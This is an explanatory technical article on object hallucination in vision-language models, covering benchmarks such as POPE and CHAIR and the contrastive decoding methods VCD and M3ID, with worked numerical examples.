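# Visual contrastive decoding: subtracting predictions made from a distorted or missing image to reduce object hallucination

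## What is object hallucination, and how is it measured?

A vision-language model is a language model that takes an image and text as input and replies in text. Object hallucination occurs when such a model mentions or affirms the presence of an object that is not in the image. Visual contrastive decoding is a family of methods that aim to reduce this error without retraining the model. These methods compare the model's prediction of each next word with a second prediction made from a degraded or missing image. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named the method.

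Object hallucination is older than today's models. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, found that between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions from the systems of the time named an object that was not in the image. Those systems were small networks built only for captioning. Newer systems add a general-purpose language model, which makes them far more capable, but they still hallucinate objects.

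### From image to next word

A user might give a vision-language model a photograph of a plate of broccoli and carrots on a dining table, with no cutlery in sight, and ask for a description. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model whose design is simple enough to follow step by step. An image encoder called CLIP turns the photograph into a grid of feature vectors, one list of numbers for each patch of the picture. A trained matrix then converts each vector into an image token, which has the same length as the language model's word representations. The language model, Vicuna, processes the image tokens in one sequence with the tokens of the user's request, which are words or pieces of words.

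Other models connect the two halves differently. InstructBLIP, for example, uses a small set of learned queries to extract the visual information (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024, survey, *Hallucination of Multimodal Large Language Models*). In both designs, the language model receives the image as additional context, and nothing in the architecture forces the next word to depend on the image.

At each step the language model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, the logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. For a token w with logit ℓ(w),

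p(w) = exp(ℓ(w)) / Σ exp(ℓ(u)),

where the sum runs over all tokens u in the vocabulary. Suppose the model has so far written "A plate of food with broccoli and a", and pretend that only four tokens could follow. The logits here are invented for illustration.

| Next token | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| carrot | 3.0 | 20.1 | 51% |
| fork | 2.5 | 12.2 | 31% |
| spoon | 1.5 | 4.5 | 11% |
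| knife | 1.0 | 2.7 | 7% |

A decoding rule then picks a token from this distribution. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so it writes "carrot" every time. Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it writes "carrot" about half the time and otherwise names a piece of cutlery that is not on the table. The choice of rule therefore changes how many hallucinated objects an experiment counts, even before any remedy is tried. Greedy decoding can still hallucinate, since it would write "fork" every time if that token's logit were 3.1.

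Several common settings lie between the two rules. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling, which draws from the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Another setting, temperature, makes the whole distribution sharper or flatter before a token is drawn.

The model appends the chosen token to the sequence and repeats the computation until it produces an end marker, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later token. Rohrbach and colleagues measured this effect by comparing a captioning system with a copy that they prevented from naming absent objects. The words after the first hallucinated object differed between the two versions 47.3% of the time, and one hallucinated object sometimes led to another, as when a hallucinated cat led to a hallucinated chair.

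### What counts, and why it happens

Bai and colleagues sort the errors into those about an object's category (a bench where there is none), its attributes (blossoms of the wrong colour) and its relations to other objects (people standing around someone when they are not). In the narrow sense, object hallucination means category errors, which most of the tests below measure. Leaving out an object that is in the picture is also a failure, but researchers usually treat it separately, partly because human judges of captions have cared more about correctness than completeness. However, Rohrbach and colleagues cite a study in which some visually impaired users of automatic captions preferred coverage.

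Researchers usually give two explanations for object hallucination. One is the language prior, meaning what the model expects to come next from the text alone. The plate of broccoli example is adapted from a case that Rohrbach and colleagues analysed, in which a system produced the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork". They trained one auxiliary model to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict the next word from the preceding words alone. The image model predicted bowl, broccoli, carrot and dining table. The text model predicted fork, spoon and bowl, so the fork was likely given the preceding words but not given the image. When they removed components from one captioning system step by step, the versions that hallucinated more also made errors that agreed more closely with the text model's predictions.

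The other explanation is object co-occurrence in the training data. A model that has seen many dining tables with chairs around them may report chairs at a table that has none. Li, Du and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, using COCO, a collection of everyday photographs labeled with 80 categories of object. Much of the models' training data came from COCO. In photographs containing a dining table, on average 56% to 66% of the objects that four models invented belonged to the ten categories that most often appear with dining tables. Random guessing among the 80 categories would give about an eighth.

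These two explanations are hard to separate because people write captions about photographs, so forks appear with broccoli in both the text and the pictures. Counting the forks a model invents doesn't show which of the two it learned from. Both explanations predict that a model will invent objects that would fit the scene, and the most widely used test relies on this.

### POPE: asking yes or no

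Li and colleagues designed POPE, short for Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation, to avoid having to parse free text. It asks "Is there a … in the image?" and checks the answer for "Yes" or "No". The standard version uses 500 COCO photographs with six questions each, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent, which makes 3,000 balanced questions. There are three such sets, which differ only in how they choose the absent objects:

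- The random setting draws them at random from the categories not marked in the photograph. For the plate of broccoli it might ask about a giraffe.
- The popular setting takes the categories most frequent in the whole dataset, such as a person or a car.
- The adversarial setting takes the categories that most often occur together with the objects in the photograph, such as a fork.

The difficulty rises in that order. InternVL2.5-26B, one of several models tested in *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025), wrongly answered "Yes" to 60 of the 1,500 questions about absent objects in the random setting, 229 in the popular setting and 361 in the adversarial setting. Li and colleagues also built versions of the test with photographs from two other datasets, A-OKVQA and GQA. Leng and colleagues used all three datasets and all three settings, for a total of 27,000 questions.

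A small example shows how the scores work. Two imaginary models answer six adversarial questions about the plate.

| Is there a … | Correct | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| broccoli | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| carrot | Yes | Yes | No |
| dining table | Yes | Yes | No |
| fork | No | Yes | No |
| knife | No | Yes | No |
| spoon | No | No | No |

| Measure | Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
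| Accuracy | correct answers ÷ all answers | 4/6 = 67% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Precision | correct "Yes" answers ÷ all "Yes" answers | 3/5 = 60% | 1/1 = 100% |
| Recall | correct "Yes" answers ÷ objects present | 3/3 = 100% | 1/3 = 33% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 75% | 50% |
| Yes rate | "Yes" answers ÷ all answers | 5/6 = 83% | 1/6 = 17% |

Model A hallucinates two objects and Model B none, yet they have the same accuracy, and Model A has the higher F1, which Li and colleagues chose as the main score. On balanced questions, accuracy always equals one half plus recall minus the Yes rate, so any two of these numbers determine the third. A model that answers "Yes" to everything gets 50% accuracy and an F1 of 67%. An early model called MultiModal-GPT got exactly those scores in the popular and adversarial settings. Bai and colleagues trace the habit to training conversations that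 rarely call for a "No". A model's POPE score can therefore change because it becomes more or less likely to answer "Yes", even if its ability to tell present objects from absent ones stays the same.

Li and colleagues tested whether the short answers reflect what a model would write unprompted by comparing them with captions from InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4. None of the 1,303 objects for which InstructBLIP answered "No" appeared in its captions, and 5 of 1,445 did for MiniGPT-4. They also argued that POPE is more stable than caption-based scoring, because LLaVA's F1 stayed between 66.7% and 68.7% under four wordings of the question. That argument is weaker than it looks because LLaVA answered "Yes" to at least 95% of the questions, and a model that nearly always says "Yes" will score about 67% whatever the wording.

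The labels are a more serious weakness. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine every question. Among questions whose official answer is "Yes", 9.3% had the wrong label and another 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among "No" questions. For instance, the original annotators had labeled a scooter as a motorcycle, so a model that correctly denied there was a motorcycle was marked wrong. Because the errors are mostly in the "Yes" questions, correcting them changes the models' ranking. InternVL2.5-26B fell from first to tenth of seventeen models by average F1.

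*SpecLook* (2026) describes a system that can answer a visual question from a single view of the image. POPE marked 234 of its single-view answers as wrong, but the corrected labels made 137 of them right and discarded 41 as ambiguous, leaving 56 real mistakes. The three corrected sets keep 2,774, 2,727 and 2,684 of their original 3,000 questions, but they don't make the test much harder. Many recent models score above 90% on both present and absent objects, so a gain of a point or two near the top of the scale may be within the label noise.

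### CHAIR: counting objects in captions

CHAIR, which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018, measures hallucination in descriptions that the model writes freely. One of their examples is the caption "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", for a photograph without a bench. A program splits the caption into words, makes them singular and maps them to COCO categories with a list of synonyms, so that "woman" counts as a person. It finds a person, a cell phone and a bench, and compares them with the objects that annotators outlined in the photograph and those that people mentioned in their own captions of it. The bench is in neither list, so CHAIR-I, the share of object mentions that are hallucinated, is one in three, or 33%.

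CHAIR-S is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object and, as with CHAIR-I, lower is better. It is informative only over several captions. A second system described the same photograph as "A woman is talking on a cell phone". Across both captions, one of the two contains a hallucinated object, so CHAIR-S is 50%, and one of the five object mentions is hallucinated, so CHAIR-I is 20%.

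CHAIR covers only the 80 COCO object categories, so it doesn't count an invented fence or cloud. It also doesn't penalize omissions, so a caption that names no objects gets a perfect CHAIR-S score.

Longer descriptions give a model more chances to mention objects that aren't in the image. When Li and colleagues asked LLaVA for "a short caption", its captions averaged 64 words and 32.7% contained an invented object. When they asked for "a brief description", the average was 91 words and 62.7% contained one. Rohrbach and colleagues had seen no clear link between length and hallucination, but their captions averaged about nine words.

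Besides length, the style of a description can affect CHAIR scores. In *CONCOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model continue descriptions from two kinds of opening, one plain and one with extra adjectives and other attributes but no extra objects. With continuations of equal length, the openings with more attributes raised CHAIR-S from 20.0% to 31.7%, while CHAIR-I barely changed (23.7% to 24.1%). A method that changes a model's style may therefore change its CHAIR-S score, regardless of how it affects the choice of objects.

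### MME, AMBER and LLaVA-Bench

*MME* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is one of three other tests that recur in the literature. It has 14 subtasks made up of yes-or-no questions, and each image has one question whose correct answer is yes and one whose correct answer is no. A subtask's score, out of 200, is the percentage of questions answered correctly plus the percentage of images with both questions answered correctly. Hallucination papers mostly use the subtasks on existence, count, position and colour. Each of these has only 30 images and 60 questions, so one changed answer can move the score by five points.

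AMBER (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) combines free descriptions with yes-or-no questions on 1,004 newly annotated images. Alongside CHAIR, it reports Cover, the share of annotated objects that a description mentions. For precision and recall, AMBER treats "No" as the positive answer, the reverse of POPE's convention, so high recall on AMBER means that a model rejects absent objects.

In LLaVA-Bench, which Liu and colleagues introduced with their model LLaVA, another language model grades open-ended answers. Its "in-the-wild" part has 60 questions about 24 images, including memes, paintings and sketches. Hallucination researchers often adapt the benchmark. For example, *Fighting Hallucinations with Counterfactuals* (2026) uses OpenAI's GPT-4V to rate descriptions from 1 to 10 for accuracy and for detail. With so few images, chance strongly affects the scores. Over three runs of the same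 LLaVA model, the score for detailed description averaged 52.5, with a standard deviation of 6.3 points, and *An Empirical Study of Scaling Instruct-Tuned Large Multimodal Models* (2023) warns that comparisons on this test might not be statistically significant.

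## How does subtracting a distorted-image prediction work?

When heavy noise obscures a photograph, a model's prediction of the next word should depend mostly on the preceding text and on which objects usually appear together. Leng and colleagues treat this prediction as an estimate of what the model would write regardless of the image, and they subtract it from the prediction for the original image.

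In the plate of broccoli example, if "fork" is about as likely with the distorted photograph as with the clear one, the photograph contributed little to that prediction, and the subtraction leaves the word's score almost unchanged. If "carrot" becomes far less likely once noise hides the plate, the photograph must have supported it, and the subtraction raises its score. *MAD* (Chung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to video with sound, starting from the same intuition that words grounded in the image should have a much higher logit with the clean input than with the degraded one, while hallucinated words should have similar logits in both.

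### The method step by step

The procedure has five steps, and the model repeats the last four for every token it writes.

1. Add random noise to a copy of the image.
2. Run the model on the real image (the original branch) and on the noised copy (the reference branch). Both runs use the same request and the same text so far.
3. Combine each token's two logits into a new score.
4. Discard the tokens that are too unlikely in the original branch.
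5. Turn the remaining scores into probabilities with softmax, draw a token, and append it to the text in both branches.

The noise in step 1 comes from diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to reverse a gradual corruption of pictures. Each small step of corruption shrinks the pixel values slightly and adds Gaussian noise ε:

v(t) = √(1 − γ) · v(t − 1) + √γ · ε.

The shrinking offsets the added noise, so the overall spread of pixel values stays about the same while the picture fades. Leng and colleagues give γ = 0.1, with 500 steps for their experiments on MME and LLaVA-Bench and 999 for POPE. At that γ, 500 steps would leave only about four trillionths of the original pixel values, so both settings would produce pure noise. Yet they plot predictions at 500 to 900 steps and describe a progressive change as the noise increases. The noise per step must therefore have been much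 smaller in practice, and the step counts are best read as positions on a scale of increasing noise.

The research group's code, DAMO-NLP-SG's *Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023), adds the noise once, after the usual preprocessing has resized the image, then passes both versions to the text-generation function, which uses the same noised copy for the whole answer. Because the noise is random, even greedy decoding varies from run to run with this method. When Leng and colleagues repeatedly tested LLaVA-1.5 on POPE with greedy decoding, accuracy was identical every time without the method but had a standard deviation of 0.28 points with it.

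For step 3, write ℓₒ(w) for a token's logit in the original branch and ℓᵣ(w) for its logit in the reference branch. The new score is

s(w) = (1 + α) · ℓₒ(w) − α · ℓᵣ(w).

Rearranging the terms makes the formula easier to interpret:

s(w) = ℓₒ(w) + α · [ℓₒ(w) − ℓᵣ(w)].

The term in brackets is the contrastive adjustment, which is the token's logit with the real image minus its logit with the noised one. The contrast strength α scales this adjustment before it is added. At α = 0 the formula gives ordinary decoding, and the default is α = 1.

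Step 4 is the plausibility cutoff. A token w stays in the running only if

pₒ(w) ≥ β · max pₒ(u),

where the maximum runs over all tokens u. The default β = 0.1 drops every token whose original probability is less than a tenth of the most likely token's. In logits, this means that a token must be within ln 10, or about 2.30, of the leader. The reference branch has no influence on which tokens survive.

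Leng and colleagues sample the next token from the adjusted distribution, and their main baseline samples from the ordinary one. The formula also works with greedy decoding, top-k sampling and other decoding methods.

Their tests on the hallucination subtasks of MME give only weak support for the default settings. LLaVA-1.5 scored 592 out of 800 with 500 noise steps and between 558 and 587 with 200, 700 or 999 steps, but these differences are smaller than the standard deviation of 36 points at 500 steps. Varying α between 0.25 and 1 changed the score by at most 13 points. Raising the cutoff β from 0.1 to 0.5 added 43 points, so the cutoff may account for part of the method's gains.

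### An example with three words

In an illustration by Leng and colleagues, a model describing a beach lists people, umbrellas and loungers, but also surfboards that are not there. In a similar, invented example, the photograph shows a dog on a beach, the model has written "On the beach there is a", and only three tokens could follow.

| Next token | Original logit | Reference logit | Adjustment | New score at α = 1 |
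|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog (present) | 4.0 | 2.0 | +2.0 | 6.0 |
| surfboard (absent) | 4.3 | 4.1 | +0.2 | 4.5 |
| kite (implausible) | 1.8 | −4.0 | +5.8 | 7.6 |

Ordinary greedy decoding would choose "surfboard", which has the highest original logit. Sampling would choose it 55% of the time, "dog" 41% and "kite" 5%. Noise hides the dog, so the logit for "dog" drops by 2.0. The logit for "surfboard" barely changes because surfboards are a likely guess for any beach. After the subtraction, "dog" scores 1.5 higher than "surfboard".

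However, "kite" has the highest new score. The real image gave it little support, but the noised image gave it even less, and the formula raises the score as that difference grows. Without a cutoff, sampling would produce "kite" 80% of the time. The cutoff excludes "kite" because its original probability is only 0.082 times that of "surfboard" (e raised to the power 1.8 − 4.3), below the threshold of 0.1.

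With "kite" gone, greedy decoding writes "dog". Sampling writes "dog" 82% of the time and "surfboard" 18%, so the method makes the hallucination less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### Where the formula and the cutoff come from

The idea of subtracting a worse prediction comes from work on text without images. Language models that always pick the most likely continuation tend to repeat themselves, and small models do this more than large ones. In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) therefore compared a large "expert" model with a small "amateur" one, such as OPT-13B (13 billion parameters) with OPT-125M (125 million). They scored each token by its log-probability under the expert minus its log-probability under the amateur.

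In one example, the preceding text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the expert gives a high probability to repeating either name. The correct continuation, "1961", has a probability of only 0.1 under the expert, but it has the highest score after the amateur's predictions are subtracted. Human judges preferred text produced this way for its coherence 2.6 times as often as text from top-p sampling.

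Visual contrastive decoding replaces the small amateur model with a second run of the expert model on a worse input. Li, Holtzman and colleagues had already described a text-only version, in which one model makes both predictions but the amateur prediction uses only the last part of the prompt. They also warned that an amateur can be too weak. Models based on counts of short word sequences gave worse results because they make so many errors that they no longer help identify the expert's typical failures. The same concern applies to images, because the second run is useful only if it makes the mistakes the model makes on clear images, and heavy noise could produce different kinds of mistakes.

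The cutoff comes from the same paper, including the value of 0.1. There it solved two problems:

- **Rewarding nonsense.** In the Honolulu example, the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the expert and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the amateur. Both models considered it absurd, but the difference in log-probability was 10.6, the largest of any token.
- **Failing to reward the obvious.** The word "unicorn" consists of two tokens, "unic" and "orn". After "unic", both models gave "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so the difference was almost zero and bad continuations could score higher. The cutoff removes those continuations, which can leave "orn" as the only candidate.

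Leng and colleagues adopted the cutoff for a similar reason. A model given a noised image still predicts words that fit grammar and common sense, so penalizing all its predictions would penalize those words too.

Their formula suffers less from both problems than the pure difference does, because it also keeps the original score. "NetMessage" has an original log-probability of about −19.6. At α = 1, the contrast adds 10.6, which raises it only to −9.0. That is still far below "1961", which starts at −2.3 and also gains from the contrast. The kite example shows that keeping the original score isn't always enough. The vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so at many steps some unlikely token may happen to have a very low reference logit.

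The formula, including its extra copy of the original prediction, has the same form as one used in image generation. A diffusion model creates a picture by starting from noise and repeatedly estimating which noise to remove. In *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, Ho and Salimans (2022) make this estimate twice, once with a label such as "malamute" and once with an empty label. They multiply the estimate with the label by (1 + w) and subtract w times the estimate without it, so w corresponds to α. A higher w improves the individual pictures but makes them less varied.

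Their reasoning also suggests how to interpret the formula for words. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a picture given a label, divided by its probability without the label, is proportional to the probability of the label given the picture. The guidance therefore favours pictures that a classifier would confidently match to the label. Since softmax turns sums of logits into products of probabilities, the formula of Leng and colleagues can be written in the same way:

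p(w) ∝ pₒ(w) · [pₒ(w) / pᵣ(w)]^α.

The ratio in brackets is how many times more likely the word is with the real image than with the noised one. The word's final probability depends on this ratio and on how plausible the word was to begin with.

Ho and Salimans randomly remove the label during training, so their network learns to make predictions without one. Visual contrastive decoding, however, involves no training, and nothing ensures that a vision-language model treats a noised image as missing information. The model may treat the noise as a picture of something, such as fog or a rough texture.

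The extra copy of the original prediction also sharpens the probability distribution. If the noised image gave every token the same logit, the reference would carry no information, but at α = 1 the formula would still double the original logits, apart from a constant that softmax cancels. This has the same effect as halving the sampling temperature. With the four logits from the broccoli example, it would raise "carrot" from 51% to 70% and lower "fork" from 31% to 26%. A comparison with ordinary sampling could therefore show fewer hallucinations even with a useless reference. Greedy decoding is a stricter baseline here because doubling the logits doesn't change which token has the highest logit.

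### When does the subtraction help?

Let A be an object in the image and B an object that is not, both competing to be the next word. Before the subtraction, A leads B by

M = ℓₒ(A) − ℓₒ(B),

which is negative if the model prefers the hallucination. Write Δ(w) = ℓₒ(w) − ℓᵣ(w) for each word's adjustment. The formula adds α · Δ(A) to the score of A and α · Δ(B) to the score of B, so the new lead is

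M + α · [Δ(A) − Δ(B)].

As Chen and colleagues point out, the contrast favours the present object only if Δ(A) is larger than Δ(B). If the two adjustments are equal, the balance between the words stays the same. If Δ(B) is larger, the contrast favours the hallucination.

The outcome in the beach example reverses if the reference logit for "surfboard" is 1.5 instead of 4.1. The adjustment for "surfboard" is then 4.3 − 1.5 = 2.8, larger than the 2.0 for "dog", and its new score is 7.1, compared with 6.0 for "dog". With "kite" removed, the subtraction raises the probability of "surfboard" from 57% to 75%.

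This could happen if something in the picture caused the hallucination, such as a long pale towel on the sand that the model misidentified as a surfboard. Noise would hide the towel as well as the dog. The logit for "surfboard" would drop, and the formula would then raise the word's score as if the image supported it. The method is designed for hallucinations that come from the model's learned associations, and it can reinforce those that come from misreading the image.

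A larger α increases the shift without changing its direction. With the original numbers, any α above 0.17 puts "dog" ahead. With the changed number, no positive α does, and α = 3 widens the lead of "surfboard" from 0.3 to 2.7.

A shift in the right direction may also be too small to change the output. In *BTS*, Shin (2026) derived the exact criterion for greedy decoding when the reference has no image, and the same algebra applies to a noised image. A rival token replaces the leading token only if it passes the cutoff and its adjustment exceeds the leader's by more than the rival's original deficit divided by α. In the first version of the example, "dog" trails "surfboard" by 0.3 and its adjustment is 1.8 larger, so it takes the lead.

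The cutoff also prevents the method from correcting hallucinations that the model predicts with very high confidence. If the cutoff removes every token except the most probable one, the model will choose that token however large α is. With β = 0.1, this always happens when the top token's original probability is above 91%, because the other tokens together have less than a tenth of that probability.

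Yes-or-no questions follow the same rule, with "Yes" and "No" as the competing tokens. If noise makes the model more inclined to answer "No" to every question, the subtraction pushes all its answers toward "Yes", whether or not the object is present.

Moving the terms around gives a condition that is easier to test. Δ(A) is larger than Δ(B) exactly when

ℓᵣ(A) − ℓᵣ(B) < ℓₒ(A) − ℓₒ(B).

Noise has to make the word for the absent object more likely relative to the other word. Leng and colleagues assume that it usually does, because they expect noise to make a model rely more on its language prior and on associations between objects in its training data.

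### Does noise make models rely on their expectations?

Their most detailed evidence is a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. They gave a model the text "The color of the banana is" and recorded the logits of four possible continuations. The published version of the paper by Leng and colleagues contains these values:

| Next token | Real image | Noised image | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
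| black | 16.72 | 12.57 | +4.15 |
| dark | 14.45 | 11.84 | +2.61 |
| green | 12.30 | 13.57 | −1.27 |
| yellow | 11.27 | 14.74 | −3.47 |

If these were the only four options, noise would reduce the probability of "black" from 89% to 8% and raise that of "yellow" from under 1% to 68%. The adjustment for "black" is 7.62 larger than the one for "yellow", so the condition holds by a wide margin.

The example supports the premise, but it doesn't show the method correcting an error. The model already preferred "black" with the clear image, so greedy decoding would have been right without subtraction. The default cutoff would also have removed "green" and "yellow", since both are more than 2.30 logits behind "black".

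A second experiment used COCO photographs to test whether noise strengthens associations from the training data. Leng and colleagues found that adding noise to the images made models hallucinate more often, both for some of the most frequent objects in COCO and for objects that commonly appear with a dining table, such as a cup or a bottle. The published chart covers only a few common objects, so it doesn't rule out that noise increases hallucinations of rare objects just as much. In that case, noise would make the model less accurate in general without strengthening these associations in particular.

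The third piece of evidence is that LLaVA-1.5's performance on POPE falls as the noise increases. This evidence has the same weakness, because a model that receives less visual information should make more mistakes whether or not it relies on its expectations.

Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, provide a more direct test. They used images with unexpected details, such as a pirate with an eagle on the shoulder instead of a parrot. They counted an image for a model only if the model gave the expected answer without an image. They then blurred the images or added noise and measured how often each of eleven open models preferred the answer the image supported.

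With clear images, the models preferred that answer in 64% to 82% of cases. The strongest blur lowered that share by 20 to 48 percentage points in the seven analyses that applied the damage at a fixed input size. Statistical fits that combined blur and noise showed an effect in the same direction in all eleven models. The effect also appeared in three recent commercial models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The premise of Leng and colleagues is therefore broadly right for images that conflict with expectations.

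Vankadaru and DuTell found that blur reduced the models' reliance on the image by a similar amount whether their prior expectation was weak or strong, and detected no interaction between blur and the strength of the prior. Noise and blur therefore seem to weaken the evidence from the image without strengthening the prior. This makes no difference to the subtraction, because the condition depends only on the balance between the two words.

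A more serious problem is that the effect is an average. Image clarity and prior strength together explained only 3% to 10% of the variation in the models' choices on images held out from the fit. The condition for the subtraction to help has to hold for each pair of competing words, and even when the average effect is reliable, noise can shift the balance the wrong way in many individual cases.

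The variation depends partly on what the damage covers. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred only the object that contradicted the expectation, the correct answer's lead over the expected one fell by 0.59 to 1.91 logits. Turning an area of the same size elsewhere in the picture gray changed the lead by at most 0.13 logits. Noise over the whole image hides the important object along with everything else that might have influenced the prediction.

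Image size also matters because some models shrink every picture to 336 or 224 pixels across, which removes most of the fine noise or blur from a large photograph. On three such models, damaging the full-size image had almost no effect, while the same damage after resizing had a clear effect. The code from DAMO-NLP-SG avoids this by adding noise after preprocessing. An implementation that added noise to the original photograph could produce two nearly identical branches, and the subtraction would then change almost nothing.

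The premise is also more likely to hold for images chosen to contradict expectations. In an ordinary photograph, the objects present are often the expected ones, so a model may still predict them when noise hides them, as with a dining table in a kitchen. The table's adjustment would then be small, and an absent object with a larger adjustment would become more likely relative to it. When Chen and colleagues measured the adjustments of LLaVA-1.5-7B on COCO photographs, the adjustments from noise favoured the objects that were present on only 41.6% of questions.

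One possible reason is that the model still processes a full set of image tokens when the photograph is noised. Shin compared subtracting a noised-image prediction with subtracting a prediction made without image tokens, and found that the two mostly changed different answers. This suggests that subtracting a noised-image prediction is "not simply an approximation of the prior".

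## What if the reference prediction sees no image at all?

Leaving out the image should give a purer estimate of the language prior than using a noisy image, because the reference branch receives only the user's request and the text so far. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) used this idea in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, which introduced Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding (M3ID). They found that the image loses influence as a caption gets longer, so M3ID gradually strengthens the subtraction.

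### Does the image lose influence as a caption grows?

To measure the image's influence at each step, Favero and colleagues compare the model's next-token probabilities with the image, pₒ, and without it, pᵣ. They call the distance between the two the prompt dependency measure, and mainly use the Hellinger distance:

H = (1/√2) · √( Σ (√pₒ(w) − √pᵣ(w))² ),

where the sum runs over all tokens w. The distance is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no possible token in common. If only two words could follow, and the image changed their probabilities from 20% and 80% to 80% and 20%, the distance would be 0.45.

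When LLaVA captioned COCO photographs, the average distance between its predictions with and without the image fell as the captions grew longer. A second version of the measure is the rank, in the image-free prediction, of the token that is most likely with the image. After about 30 tokens the average rank was close to 1, so the model's top choice was nearly always the same with or without the image.

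Hallucinated objects became more frequent over the same stretch of text, but a token's position in the caption could explain both trends. A caption may name the main objects first and then move on to small or background details, which are harder to recognise. Early mistakes can also lead to later ones, as Rohrbach and colleagues found.

A low distance at a particular token doesn't necessarily mean hallucination either. After "peanut", a model predicts "butter" whether or not it has the image. In one caption Favero and colleagues analysed, the words "likely a chef" made "kitchen" probable from the text alone, and the image did show a kitchen. The text already contained information that the model had taken from the image. Conversely, a model that misreads an image can name an absent object even when the distance is high.

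An experiment on POPE comes closer to a causal test. Favero and colleagues put extra neutral sentences between the image and the answer, such as a note about how they would score the answer. Accuracy fell from 64.9% to 55.6% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA and from 63.8% to 57.9% for the 13-billion-parameter version. The models had written nothing yet, so their own earlier mistakes can't explain the drop. However, the longer instruction may also have confused them somewhat.

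Later work found the same decline. *CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) measured the same distance and found that it fell steeply. *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) examined attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token. Text received more than 90% of the attention even when image tokens outnumbered text tokens, and the image's share shrank as answers grew longer. Some of that shrinkage is expected, because every new word adds a text token while the number of image tokens stays fixed.

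### How M3ID works

M3ID treats the decline as forgetting. It assumes that the model's actual prediction is a mixture of the image-free prediction and an ideal prediction p* that never forgets the image:

log pₒ(w) = γ · log p\*(w) + (1 − γ) · log pᵣ(w), with γ = e^(−λt).

Here t is the number of tokens written so far and λ is the rate of forgetting. Solving for the ideal prediction gives

log p\*(w) = log pₒ(w) + (e^(λt) − 1) · [log pₒ(w) − log pᵣ(w)].

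This is Leng and colleagues' subtraction formula with a contrast strength α that grows with each token. Using log-probabilities instead of logits makes no difference, because it shifts all the scores at a given step by the same amount. Favero and colleagues got their best results with λ = 0.02.

| Tokens written | Weight of the ideal prediction (γ) | Contrast strength (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 |
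| 10 | 82% | 0.22 |
| 35 | 50% | 1.01 |
| 50 | 37% | 1.72 |
| 100 | 14% | 6.39 |
| 200 | 2% | 53.6 |

The contrast strength passes 1, the default for noised images, after about 35 tokens. Fitting an exponential curve to the measured decline in Hellinger distance gives λ = 0.016, close to the best value. But small errors in λ matter in long texts. At 100 tokens, λ = 0.016 gives a contrast strength of 3.95, compared with 6.39 for the best value.

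The fit also doesn't show that the model forgets the image, because the distance would fall in the same way if the caption gradually came to include everything the model had extracted from it. In that case, a strong correction would penalise words that are predictable and correct.

The method's name comes from the term in square brackets, which is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the image, given the text so far. If the image makes a word four times as likely, the term is log 4, or 1.39. The term is zero if the image makes no difference and negative if the image makes the word less likely. M3ID therefore starts by choosing the most probable word and increasingly favours the word most specific to the image.

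Specificity is a poor basis for choosing tokens that depend mainly on the preceding text, such as prepositions or the "butter" in "peanut butter". M3ID therefore applies the correction only when the most likely token's original probability is below a confidence threshold, which was 0.3 in the best setting.

Favero and colleagues use a kitchen photograph that shows a toaster but no fridge as an illustration. Suppose the model gives "fridge" a probability of 25% with or without the image, and "toaster" 20% with it and 5% without it. The adjustment is zero for "fridge" and 1.39 for "toaster", so "toaster" scores higher once α exceeds 0.16, which happens at t = 8. If "fridge" had 35% with the image, the threshold would switch the correction off and greedy decoding would choose "fridge".

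This threshold determines whether M3ID corrects a step at all, but unlike the plausibility cutoff, it doesn't limit which tokens can benefit. With the threshold set to 1, the correction was almost always on. When Favero and colleagues used that setting and also increased the correction's strength, the captions broke down into random tokens, some of them in Cyrillic.

### What M3ID achieved

Favero and colleagues tested M3ID on 5,000 COCO photographs. Their baseline sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which is close to greedy decoding, so sharpening the distribution can explain less of the gains than it could in a comparison with ordinary sampling. They also tested an image-free reference with a constant α and a plausibility cutoff. As in AMBER, Cover is the percentage of annotated objects mentioned.

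| Model and caption | CHAIR-S, baseline | CHAIR-S, constant α | CHAIR-S, M3ID | Cover, baseline | Cover, M3ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B, short | 17.5 | 14.8 | 13.8 | 53.3 | 55.1 |
| LLaVA 13B, short | 18.5 | 14.5 | 13.2 | 55.2 | 54.0 |
| LLaVA 7B, detailed | 35.6 | 33.7 | 28.8 | 71.1 | 67.4 |
| LLaVA 13B, detailed | 31.8 | 28.7 | 27.5 | 67.0 | 68.2 |

With a constant α, the image-free reference already achieves about three quarters of the improvement on short captions. A growing α should matter most in long captions. It does for the 7B model, but those captions also mention fewer of the objects that are in the image. For the 13B model, the growing α adds only 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.8.

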